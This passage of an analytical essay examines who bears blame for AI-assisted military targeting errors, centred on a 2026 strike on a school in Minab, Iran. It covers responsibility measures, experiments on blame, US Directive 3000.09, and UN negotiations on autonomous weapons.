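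Congress has asked for more information about the strike than it is known to have received. In March, more than 120 Democratic members wrote to Hegseth to ask how far the military had used AI in its strikes on Iran and whether it would investigate Minab as a war crime. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports a further demand on 13 July. On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not guarantee control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Such a hearing can inform lawmakers, but it does not require the people who planned the strike to explain their actions.

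In September the UN mission went further than any American body, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the investigators found American forces had acted recklessly. The United States did not answer the mission's three letters.

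This finding conflicts with the US military's position after Kunduz that ignorance of the building's use ruled out a war crime. If recklessness is enough for a war crime, a commander who attacks without checking a years-old file may be guilty even if they sincerely believe the file. Crootof, by contrast, holds that only people who act wilfully should face criminal liability for acts in war. The legal scholar Gabor Rona thought the mission could have said more to make its case convincing (*Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, 2026). The mission's finding also concerns a state and does not establish which officer was reckless.

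Iran says it has taken legal action over the strike in the United States and four European countries. Press TV's *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026) reported on 22 November that the government had submitted evidence to courts in all five countries. Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026) adds that, according to Iranian vice president Majid Ansari, some suits had been filed and others were still being registered. Press TV is an Iranian state outlet, and Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, was repeating Press TV's report, so the two do not confirm each other. No court record or independent report is known to support the claim.

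Lawsuits over the Minab strike would face serious obstacles. An American court that followed *Koohi* would probably dismiss negligence claims against both the government and its contractors, and the United States could invoke state immunity in European courts.

### Who could have prevented the strike

The crew that launched the missiles had the least control over the mistake. They fired at coordinates that other people had prepared, and probably had no way to learn what stood there. The analyst who recorded the changes in 2019 did the most to prevent the mistake. The people who ran the tool and the database had a much better chance than the analyst of knowing that the tool was unconnected, and after the 2020 audit they had a reason to check.

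The CENTCOM staff who prepared the target are harder to judge. They had the power to stop the strike, because a target identified as a school comes off the list. But they may have had very little time, an official entry that listed the site as military, and a mistaken belief that Maven would warn them. If each of them had only minutes and no duty to look beyond the file, they were close to being nominal approvers. Anyone who had time to vet the target but skipped the vetting deserves a substantial share of the blame.

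The people who set the conditions had more control. A commander could have held back targets whose files were years old, since a fixed compound would still have been there the next day. Hegseth chose to cut the civilian-protection staff, and he could have foreseen, without knowing anything about Minab, that a smaller staff would identify fewer schools. The cuts resemble the commander's removal of the hospital register in the clinic example. Hegseth could reply that the database was wrong long before he took office and that target vetting was a separate safeguard. Those points would reduce his share of the blame but not remove it.

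Investigators seem to have looked beyond the people who carried out the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* says they interviewed service members involved, and their reported findings include the database and the staff cuts. Those findings cover a wider range of causes than the Navy acknowledged in its public summary of the Gettysburg shootdown. But it is not known whether investigators questioned Hegseth, the managers of the database or anyone at Palantir. The inquiry's breadth also seems to have slowed it, since the official who spoke to CNN attributed the late findings to the many layers of failure.

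On this evidence, Minab looks most like the outcome in which people who deserve some blame escape it. It is not a responsibility gap, because several people could probably have prevented the deaths by taking reasonable care. A human analyst who relied on the same stale entry without any software could have been criticized in the same way. No individual is known to have been punished, so it is not blame concentration so far either. The unpublished report could still lead to sanctions against a junior planner or a commander, or to no sanctions.

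### Whether the machine can absorb the blame

In the Minab case, some critics feared the reverse of a moral crumple zone, with AI absorbing blame that belonged to the Pentagon. A program could serve as an excuse even if it cannot deserve blame, because people might stop asking about the officials once they heard that a computer was involved.

For about two weeks in March, suspicion of Claude drew attention away from the database and the staff cuts. American officials did not encourage the suspicion. They said that people had made the mistake, perhaps because the officials wanted to keep using the software, or simply because it was true. The suspicion also led members of Congress to ask more questions about how the military chose its targets.

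Albergotti points out that Uber's self-driving program closed after a single accident, and that a similar incident ended the robotaxi service of General Motors' subsidiary Cruise in San Francisco. Those companies depended on public trust and on permission to use public roads, whereas Palantir's main customer for Maven is the military, which shares its interest in defending the system and was planning to expand it after the strike.

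Blaming AI is therefore more likely to work as an excuse when the blame is vague. For example, saying "the system failed to flag the target" suggests a malfunction that nobody could have prevented. A useful inquiry would establish who told the CENTCOM staff that Maven checked for stale data, whether anyone had tested whether it did, and who decided that the planners no longer needed time to check the data themselves.

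## Measuring an approver's control, and experiments on whom people blame

How much blame the approvers in Gaza and Minab deserve depends partly on how much they really decided. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose measuring this by comparing a person's decisions with a machine's recommendations and calculating what share of the outcome the machine had not already settled. Experiments by other researchers on whom people blame help show whether a person with little control also receives little blame.

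### The approver's share

The measure uses entropy, which in information theory quantifies how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, the maximum for two possible outcomes. A coin that lands heads 95% of the time has an entropy of about 0.29 bits because its result is easier to predict, and a two-headed coin has an entropy of zero.

For an officer who approves or rejects targets, the share is

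H(X|Y) / H(X)

where X is the officer's decision and Y is the machine's recommendation. H(X) is the uncertainty about the officer's decision before an observer sees the recommendation, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the recommendation reveals nothing about the decision, the share is 1. If it reveals everything, the share is 0.

Suppose a program classifies half of all buildings as targets, and the officer agrees with it 95% of the time, whichever answer it gives.

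- The officer approves half the buildings (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5), so H(X) is 1 bit.
- After seeing the recommendation, an observer still faces a 5% chance that the officer will disagree, so H(X|Y) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29 bits.

The officer's share is therefore about 0.29. An officer who always agrees has a share of 0.

The result depends heavily on which cases the calculation includes. Douer and Meyer assume that the operator can also attack objects the machine has rejected, whereas the approvers in Gaza mostly dealt with names that Lavender had already selected. Suppose a program nominates one building in 100, and the officer rejects 5% of the nominations and never sees the other buildings. Counting every building gives the officer a share of about 0.04. Counting only the nominated ones gives a share of 1, because the recommendation is always the same,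 so it cannot explain why the officer approved some and rejected others. Anyone who quotes such a figure after a strike should say which cases it covers.

Douer and Meyer applied the model to an imaginary weapon that classifies objects while a human has the final say. They assumed a rational operator who knows how accurate the machine is. The operator's share falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from everything else, as measured on a standard scale. This is true whether the weapon waits for approval or attacks unless the operator stops it. The share rises if the operator and the designers disagree strongly about how bad each kind of error is. An operator who minds killing civilians far more than the designers did has a reason to overrule even a very accurate machine.

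Douer and Meyer conclude that keeping a human in the loop does not by itself give that person a meaningful part in the outcome. This supports the worry about nominal approvers, but a low share is weak evidence that a particular approver was nominal. An officer who studies every building for an hour and always finds that the program was right has a share of 0, the same as an officer who never looks. An officer who ignores the program and tosses a coin has a share of 1. By Himmelreich's definition, all three controlled whether each building was attacked, because no strike would have gone ahead without their approval. The share measures how far a person's decisions differ from the machine's, not whether the person could refuse or judged well.

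The share also leaves out duties and knowledge. Douer and Meyer distinguish "role responsibility", a person's duties, from "causal responsibility", the person's actual contribution to the outcome, and measure only the second. The share does not show whether the officer had a duty to consult a hospital register, knew the program's error rate or had been told to hurry. The model also does not account for time, so a 20-second review and a 20-minute review get the same score if they lead to the same decisions.

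### Judging a single decision

An average over many decisions cannot settle what someone deserves for one of them. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore suggests two further measures for inquiries. One estimates how much a person's judgement should have relied on their own information rather than the machine's. The other compares the action they chose with the best one available, given what they knew at the time.

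In one of their examples, a machine reports a signal, such as a fault or an attack. The machine's record implies a 72% chance that the report is right, but the operator's own observations imply only a 1% chance of a signal. Combining the two gives an 8% chance of a signal, and the operator's own information accounts for 79% of that judgement. The operator ignores the alert, which turns out to be correct. The decision still gets the highest score for reasonableness, even though such decisions are wrong 8% of the time. Such a score would help an inquiry avoid judging the operator in hindsight.

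But the second measure requires someone to put a value on each outcome. Suppose an officer believes there is a 90% chance that a building is a depot and a 10% chance that it is a clinic. Bombing it is the better choice only if destroying a clinic by mistake is less than nine times as bad as sparing a depot by mistake. If an inquiry used the army's own values, an officer who applied them would look reasonable even if the values were indefensible. The inquiry would then have to ask who set them.

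The measure also counts only the information that the officer had. An officer who did not open the hospital register would get the same score as one who had no register, although only the first would be to blame for not knowing what it contained. An inquiry could use these calculations to test a claim such as "the machine left me no choice", but it would still need to find out what the officer should have checked.

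### A test with students

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the original measure on 60 students at Tel Aviv University, who played factory inspectors. Each student saw rectangles and decided which ones represented defective items. Defective items tended to be longer, but some were shorter than some of the intact ones. A red or green light showed a machine's verdict. The researchers varied how hard the rectangles were to tell apart and how accurate the machine was. They then compared the share of responsibility that a perfectly rational inspector would have had with the share they calculated from the students' actual decisions.

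| Student | Machine | Rational inspector's share | Students' average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The less accurate students relied far too little on the accurate machine. They would have done better by obeying the light every time, so their larger share reflected overconfidence rather than useful oversight. A second experiment with 30 students had a similar result. Their measured share was 43%, while a rational inspector's would have been 12%. Relying too little on a machine is the opposite of automation bias, but the students had 30 seconds for each rectangle and no superior demanding faster approvals.

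The students also rated how much they had contributed. Across the six experimental groups, the average measured share correlated closely with both the calculated share (0.98) and the students' ratings (0.94). These correlations compare only six averages, so they are weak evidence about whether any one person judges their own contribution accurately. The ratings depended more on how good the students thought the machine was than on what they had contributed. An officer might therefore sincerely say "I only followed the system" mainly because the system seemed impressive.

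### The dairy operator

A different result came from people judging someone else's mistake at work. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied an Israeli dairy where sensors report when a milk tank is empty and the control-room operator then starts a cleaning cycle that pumps detergent into it. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and reports a full tank as empty, but an alert is right 99.975% of the time. Climbing up to check a tank costs the dairy about 750 shekels in lost production, while a wrongly cleaned tank costs about 5,000. The cheapest policy is to obey every alert, which gives the operator a share of zero.

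The researchers asked five employees about an imaginary operator who obeyed a false alert without checking it and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The employee who worked as an operator assigned the imaginary operator little responsibility, while the shift supervisor, quality manager, finance chief and production worker assigned full responsibility. In another story, the operator checked the alert, found that it was correct and delayed production by 15 minutes. Most employees thought this was right, but three still held the operator responsible for the delay. Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal, which is appropriate for five respondents.

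The critics in the first story also had a better case than the calculation suggests. The supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank normally lasts about four hours. The operator could have learned this by calling the supervisor, but the calculation included only obeying the alert or spending 15 minutes on an inspection. An operator can therefore have a share of zero and still have neglected a duty.

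### When a person and a machine both make a mistake

Larger experiments have asked the public to judge strangers. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in which Americans read short stories about a car that kills a pedestrian. In the main stories, either a human or a machine drives while the other monitors and can intervene. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one far more, whether human or machine.

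When the human and the car both made a mistake, participants blamed the human more. On a 100-point scale, the difference was about 17 points in each of the first two studies, which had 786 and 382 participants. It was 4 points in the third, with 389 participants, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. In the fourth, 375 people read about the crash in realistic newspaper articles, and the difference was 11 points. It shrank to 2.6 points when the researchers repeated this study with a nationally representative sample of 2,000.

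The last result is the best guide to American public opinion, but the effect is small. Participants gave both the human and the machine (or its manufacturer) roughly two-thirds of the maximum blame, so the human's mistake hardly reduced the company's blame. The first study offers stronger support for Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. When a machine made the same driving mistake in two stories, it received a blame score of 68 if a second machine failed to correct it, but only 57 if a human failed to do so.

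Unlike these stories, *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, a study in Scientific Reports, directly addresses whether people make allowances for a human who had little chance to intervene. Its participants mainly blamed the driver rather than the vehicle or the manufacturer, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. That recognition makes the study better evidence of unfair blame than the comparison between human and machine.

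The finding is worrying for an officer who must approve a program's targets in 20 seconds, because an inquiry might establish that the officer had almost no time and still treat the approval as the main cause.

### When the machine acts alone

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2023) turned Sparrow's example of the massacred soldiers into an experiment with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In the scenario, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but the pilot bombs surrendering troops instead. Some participants read that the pilot was human, others that it was an AI system able to make its own decisions. They then rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and the general from 1 to 7.

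Participants held the human pilot more responsible than the AI by 0.89 standard deviations, a large difference. But the AI's average rating was above the middle of the scale, although Sparrow had expected people to balk at the idea of a morally responsible machine. Participants also held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending the human, by 0.65 standard deviations. Still, they considered the general who sent the AI less responsible than the human pilot in the other version of the story.

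The average rating for the pilot and the general together was about the same in both versions. Kneer and Christen take this as support for the retribution gap, since people seem to want someone to blame even when philosophers think nobody deserves it. The support is indirect, because participants rated moral responsibility, not their desire to punish anyone. The stable average also hides a change in where the blame went, since any blame placed on the AI would have no effect on a person. Kneer and Christen cite an experiment by Feier and colleagues in which superiors could escape punishment more easily by delegating a task to a machine than to a human.

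Research on whether people blame machines less than humans is mixed. Kneer and Christen cite studies, including work by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues, in which people blamed artificial agents as much as humans or more, and other studies in which people blamed them less. Blame seems to depend partly on how independent the machine is in the story. According to Safety+Health's *Who (or what) gets blamed when robots are involved*, 164 participants in a North Carolina State University study typically blamed a worker who was operating a robot. The researchers thought workers might be quick to blame a robot acting by itself.

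McManus, Mesick and Rutchick found in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* that people blamed soldiers who caused harm themselves more than soldiers who had handed their duties to robots. Participants moved blame to others as the human became less involved, or when the human did not know about the programming that led to the harm. This is more encouraging than the study of partly automated cars, because it suggests that people sometimes consider control and knowledge when assigning blame.

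The newest of these experiments, reported in *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), found no bias against humans. The three studies, with 628 people, used stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine acted independently. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, whether human or machine. In the third study, the more participants blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

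Awad and colleagues' participants gave the human extra blame both when the human supervised a machine driver and when the machine supervised a human driver. The contrast with their results is therefore hard to explain by people expecting a human supervisor to catch a machine's mistakes. A simpler possibility is that the bias is real but small, and a study of a few hundred people could easily miss a difference of 2.6 points.

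Together, the experiments suggest that who is most at risk of unfair blame depends on the type of system. Someone who shares control with a machine tends to receive somewhat more blame than the machine, and in one study received most of it despite a recognised excuse. An officer using a decision-support system is in roughly this position. When an autonomous weapon acts alone, people blame the weapon and the commander who sent it. Whether they blame the commander too much depends on what the commander could have foreseen, which Kneer and Christen do not specify in their story.

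### Whether commanders feel responsible

In *Command responsibility in military AI contexts*, Oimann and Salatino (2025), of Belgium's Royal Military Academy, review earlier experiments to ask whether psychology supports holding commanders responsible for what autonomous weapons do. They note that observers are willing to blame a commander who sends a machine, but the evidence on how commanders feel is less reassuring.

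Psychologists study this through the "sense of agency", a person's awareness of causing an action and its effects. They often measure it indirectly by asking people to estimate the time between an action and its result. People tend to perceive a shorter interval when they have acted themselves than when something has moved them passively. In experiments by Caspar and colleagues that Oimann and Salatino describe, people had a weaker sense of agency both when they gave orders and when they carried them out. But when asked directly, participants rated themselves more responsible after giving orders to a robot than to a human.

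A chain of command could therefore leave everyone feeling less responsible, even while the public blames many people. Oimann and Salatino do not think this excuses commanders, since people already hold them responsible for what human subordinates do, where the same effect occurs. They are right that feeling responsible is different from deserving blame. The finding matters more for prevention, because a commander who feels little connection to a strike may take less care over how the staff check it.

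### From stories to real inquiries

Participants in these experiments are told in a short story who made a mistake and often what each side could have done. An inquiry has to investigate these facts. The story also limits whom participants can blame. Awad's participants could choose between a driver and a car or its manufacturer, but a military inquiry can look at many more upstream actors.

The experiments are probably most relevant to the public's first reaction. Awad and colleagues point out that real news reports contain more upsetting details, and that opinion articles and community leaders also influence what people think. The footage of the Uber safety driver probably influenced people in this way, whereas after the Minab strike the public knew of no individual approver to blame.

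Formal military inquiries differ much more from the experiments. The people who decide on discipline often know the accused and live with the consequences. Politics may also affect the penalty, as it probably did after the two airliner shootdowns. A difference of 3 to 17 points on a blame scale cannot explain why one shootdown led to prison sentences and the other to medals.

A more useful experiment would give serving officers the file on a mistaken strike and ask them to recommend a penalty, or none, for everyone from the approver to the ministry. Some files would say that the approver had an hour to review the target, and others that a commander had ordered the review done in 20 seconds. If the officers recommended the same penalty for the approver in both versions, that would be strong evidence that they ignore how little control an approver had. If they penalized the approver less and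 the commander more in the 20-second version, that would suggest that they can assign responsibility higher up the chain of command when the file shows who limited the review.

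## Rules that name a responsible human in advance

Many writers and officials want to name a person in advance who will be responsible for whatever a machine does. An inquiry would then always have somebody to question. But that person might be an officer with 20 seconds to review each target, and the rule would then close the responsibility gap by concentrating blame on that officer.

### Accepting responsibility for what a machine will do

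The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose the boldest version of such a rule in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015). They agree with Sparrow that somebody must be responsible for every act in war, but think he overlooked what they call "blank check" responsibility. A person of sufficiently high standing would agree beforehand to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon did, even if nothing except the agreement connected them to the deaths it caused. In exchange, they would have the prestige of a high office.

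Sparrow objected that an agreement gives a commander no more control over the weapon. How much this matters depends on what the commander has agreed to. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan must repay it if the friend defaults, even though the guarantor did nothing wrong. A general could similarly promise to explain a wrongful strike in public and resign over it. A ship's captain already has duties like these. But promising to accept punishment doesn't make someone deserve it. If a parent volunteered to go to prison for a child's crime, a court that agreed would be punishing an innocent person. A blank check therefore fills the gap in accountability but not the gap in blame. An army that convicted the general of a crime because of the weapon's error would be scapegoating the general, even with the general's consent.

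The proposal also gives generals a strong reason to demand better tests before signing, since a bad strike could end their careers. If no general will sign, the army learns that its generals don't trust the weapon. This works only for senior people, because a lieutenant cannot demand better tests and has not freely agreed if a superior orders them to sign.

In *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard would rely on more than a signature to assign responsibility to the individuals who design, develop or deploy a system. These people know that the system may do something they cannot predict. If they go ahead anyway, they make what Taddeo and Blanchard call a "moral gambit" and accept responsibility for the unexpected effects as well as the intended ones. Taddeo and Blanchard limit this to non-lethal uses,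 though a system meant to be non-lethal can still injure people. Their proposal would therefore not cover the bombing of the clinic.

They attach several safeguards. The people making the gambit must be able to understand the system and judge how predictable it is. Each use must be necessary and come after an analysis of risks and benefits. The army needs a process for finding mistakes, assessing the harm and compensating for it. Auditors must examine both the system and how the army buys and deploys it.

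Knowingly taking a risk is a better basis for responsibility than a promise, but whether the risk leads to harm depends on luck. Suppose two officers deploy the same system after the same audit, and each accepts a 1% chance that it will seriously injure a civilian. They make the same decision for the same reasons, but only one deployment injures a civilian, so only one officer has an injury to answer for. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of luck can make one person more blameworthy than another. If it cannot, an inquiry should consider only whether accepting a 1% risk was reasonable, and reach the same answer for both officers.

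### Too little punishment or too much caution

In a reply to Taddeo and Blanchard, a critic doubts that armies would make their proposal work. The critic starts from the principle that a person who is morally responsible for serious damage should face some consequence, unless there is a good reason against it. In the critic's example, an imaginary senior official named Jay follows all the safeguards and takes the risk of deploying a system, which then causes serious damage. The critic expects that Jay would face no consequences, and points to the Kabul drone strike, after which the Pentagon punished nobody.

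The critic also cites a 2014 report on Afghanistan in which Amnesty International called American military justice "commander-driven". The system lacked independent prosecutors, so commanders decided whether a case went to trial, even when an investigation might call their own conduct into question. It also relied largely on soldiers' own accounts of their actions. The critic expects little outside pressure, since voters know little about foreign policy and only ten reporters covered the Pentagon full-time in 2010.

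The critic then argues that if the safeguards do work, they create the opposite problem. Officials would know they could lose their careers if a machine injured people, but few would blame them for leaving it unused, even if using it would have saved lives. The critic compares them to drug regulators. In the early 1980s, Henry Miller led the team at the US Food and Drug Administration that reviewed the first genetically engineered insulin. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Miller got the signature from the supervisor's boss while the supervisor was on vacation.

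The evidence that soldiers behave this way is thinner. Most United Nations peacekeepers may now use lethal force to protect civilians, a change that followed the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica, but they rarely do. The international lawyers Cedric Ryngaert and Nico Schrijver list fear of penalties for acting among the reasons, along with weak missions and slow decisions, but they do not show how much that fear contributes. Air-defence crews face almost the reverse incentive, because a crew that holds its fire may die. Excessive caution is more likely in a planned strike, where few people notice a target that the army left alone. Even there, some extra caution might be welcome, because an official who had to answer personally for old target files might have held back the one on the Minab school.

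The reply considers an army that punishes almost nobody and an army whose officials expect punishment for any mishap. The named officer has more to fear from an army that ignores most incidents but punishes somebody when one becomes a scandal. Yesh Din says Israeli military prosecutors have tended to act this way. Naming an officer in advance would make that officer the obvious person to punish after a scandal, without making such an army punish more consistently.

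### US Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. The 2023 version was still current in the spring of 2026. Under the directive, engineers must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the situation. A commander can exercise human judgment without manually controlling a weapon, by deciding where, when and why to use it, even if nobody approves the individual targets.

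The directive requires the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. It also requires personnel to exercise judgement "while remaining responsible for the development, deployment, and use of AI capabilities" (quoted in Wood 2026, *AI, Trust, and Teaming*). This wording covers people who develop and deploy AI as well as those who use it, but it does not divide the responsibility among them, so an inquiry into a wrongful strike could apply it to an engineer, a general or the operator.

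In return, the Pentagon must train operators and give them a display they can readily understand. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. But the directive sets no minimum time for a decision and gives operators no special right to refuse to use a weapon they distrust. Soldiers must already refuse clearly unlawful orders, but an order to attack a supposed depot does not look unlawful.

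The directive gives much more power to a few senior officials. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve certain autonomous weapons before the Pentagon formally develops them, and a similar group must approve them again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need, and Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver. The reviewing officials can study test results and stop a weapon, so it would be fairer to name them as responsible than a soldier who receives the weapon years later. Yet the directive does not set out how they would answer for their approval if the weapon killed the wrong people.

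The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it appears not to cover software that only proposes targets. That would leave out both the clinic program and the planning software used before the Minab strike. Because the directive regulates weapons that choose their own targets, it offers little protection to a person who nominally approves targets chosen by software.

### The UN expert group's draft

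Diplomats have been negotiating over similar questions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE on LAWS) drafted elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The group's *Rolling text* (draft of 18 December 2025) covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator", so it also leaves out software that needs a person's approval for each strike.

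The draft makes "States, parties to armed conflict, and individuals" answerable for their decisions about these weapons, "since responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This applies throughout the weapon's life, so the individuals could include a designer or a procurement official. Commanders must operate the weapons within a "responsible chain of human command and control".

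But the draft is firmer about holding individuals accountable than about giving them the means to do their job. States "must ensure individual accountability", but they "should provide" understandable displays, guidance and training. They also should limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, make sure that people can switch the weapon off in time, and reduce automation bias. In a legal text, "must" normally creates a duty, while "should" makes a recommendation. A state could therefore fulfil its duty to hold individuals accountable, ignore the recommendations, and punish an operator it had never properly trained. The draft reduces this danger by banning the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. However, it gives operators no right to refuse, and armies would still investigate themselves through "internal mechanisms".

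The choice between "judgement" and "control" also affects operators. At the group's March 2026 session, the American delegation reportedly opposed the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgment and care". Good faith is a state of mind, and an operator can have it without any power over the weapon. The American wording might protect an operator who made an honest mistake, but it would not oblige the army to give that operator a real choice.

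At the same session, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control over weapons. This is true of the operator of a weapon that nobody can control, but not of the official who knowingly sent it into battle, because that official controlled the decision and can answer for it.

Before the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep a paragraph on human control, including oversight by a responsible chain of command. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, later told a preparatory meeting that the agreed text included control, human judgement and measures on accountability. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs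 had gone, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Some of the December wording may therefore be missing from the final report. Human Rights Watch still considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

### The November 2026 review conference

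States met in Geneva in November to decide whether to start those negotiations. A clear majority at first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The majority kept weakening its proposal to win over Russia and the United States. By about 2 a.m. on 21 November the text no longer promised a treaty, but Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later both phrases were gone, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

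The experts will report back in 2028. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, notes that the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel, like the United States, had resisted binding rules. Russia had told the September meeting that existing law applied fully to these weapons and that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

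The existing law of war still applies, and individuals can be prosecuted under it. But for at least the next two years, each army will probably decide for itself who is answerable for an autonomous weapon and how much power that person has. A future agreement might not help the approvers in Gaza or the planners at CENTCOM unless states widen its scope to cover software that proposes targets.

### When the overseer cannot do the task

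Rules like these assume that a trained person can catch a machine's mistakes. Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, challenged that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some forbid decisions made solely by a machine, while others require officials to keep their discretion or to have meaningful input. Green found that the available evidence suggests people cannot do the oversight these policies expect.

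He argues that such policies can do harm as well as fail. They create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm. When the algorithm makes a mistake, the agency that chose it and the company that sold it can blame an overseer who was supposed to catch the mistake but could not do the task. This is very close to Elish's moral crumple zone, except that a rule meant to protect the public has created it.

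Green's evidence comes mainly from civilian settings, and soldiers may do better, as the experiment with West Point cadets suggests. Green would require an agency to show that people can oversee an algorithm before the agency adopts it. An army could do this by hiding known mistakes among the targets in an exercise and counting how many its officers catch at normal speed. If trained officers with 20 seconds per target miss nine out of ten mistakes, then most colleagues of an officer who misses one in war would have missed it too. A rule that blames that officer would punish an ordinary human limit that the army had measured or could have measured.

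### Treating the operator as a handler

The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood proposes that armies treat people who work with opaque AI systems as handlers, who would get to know their machines as soldiers get to know their combat dogs. A dog's mind is also opaque, and a dog can disobey, but a good handler learns to sense when it is likely to misbehave and decides when to take off the leash.

On this model, a handler would join the system while engineers were still training it, study its data and mistakes, and try to trick it. In battle, an officer could order the handler to carry out a task with the system, but the handler would have to judge whether using it was lawful and halt the strike if it was too dangerous. Afterwards, the handler would help technicians find out what went wrong and have some say over retraining. In return, Wood holds the handler responsible for what the AI does, as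 a dog handler is responsible for the dog's mistakes.

This arrangement is much fairer than the one most operators get. It might have helped before the Minab strike, when some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Anyone who had tested Maven with an old file would have learned that it gave no warning.

Wood acknowledges that the comparison with dogs is limited, because a network can spread one error across many weapons at once and an enemy can corrupt the data a system learns from. Other differences also weaken the case for blaming the handler. A company can update a program overnight, leaving the handler with instincts about a version that no longer exists. Nobody can watch a program that ranks tens of thousands of people as closely as a handler can watch one dog. Wood also warns that nobody can be sure how a system will behave in a new environment, and wars constantly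 create new environments.

A dog handler's responsibility depends on what the handler could have known. If the kennel concealed that a dog had attacked children before, the kennel deserves most of the blame for the next attack. Likewise, an AI handler should be blamed for ignoring a familiar warning sign, but not for a fault that the manufacturer hid or that no reasonable test would have found. Like the general who accepts responsibility in advance, the handler can owe an explanation for every mistake without deserving blame for all of them.

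### When naming a person is fair

*Meaningful Human Command* describes Australian military doctrine as giving a commander responsibility, authority and accountability together. A rule that makes an operator responsible and accountable without enough authority departs from that principle. Naming someone in advance is fair only if that person has real authority to refuse, enough time and information, and a rank that matches what they must answer for.

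Authority to refuse means being able to stop the attack without being punished for it. An inquiry can test for this authority by asking what happened to people who refused. If they lost their posts, the authority was mostly formal.

The person needs enough time to make the check that would reveal a mistake. Suppose a commander expects an officer to clear 200 target buildings in an eight-hour shift. If looking up a building in the hospital register takes five minutes, the officer can check at most 96. The commander has in effect decided that more than half the buildings will go unchecked, and should answer for that decision.

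The officer needs information from a source other than the software, such as the register or fresh surveillance. Without it, more time would not help the officer check the software's confidence score. The officer also needs to know how often the software is wrong and which checks it does not make.

A person's rank limits what they can fairly answer for. A lieutenant can answer for failing to open the register, but not for the decision to buy the software. Anyone who accepts responsibility for everything a system does must be senior enough to take it out of service.

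| Person named | Power to refuse | Time to decide | Information | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer who signs a blank check | Can decline to sign | Before the weapon is used | Not specified | High |
| Operator under Directive 3000.09 | No special right | No minimum | Training and a clear display | Any |
| Senior reviewers under the directive | Can block the weapon | Before development and before use | Test results | Very high |
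| Individuals under the UN draft | No special right | No minimum | Training recommended | Any |
| AI handler | Can halt a strike | No minimum | Long experience with the system | Not specified |

The senior reviewers come closest to meeting all four conditions, but only for the decision to approve a weapon, because they never see the individual targets.

The conditions can be partly met, so an officer who had two minutes when the job needed five may still deserve some blame. People can also lose an excuse by accepting bad working conditions that they could have refused. A commander who agreed to 200 targets a shift to impress a superior cannot later use the pace as an excuse.

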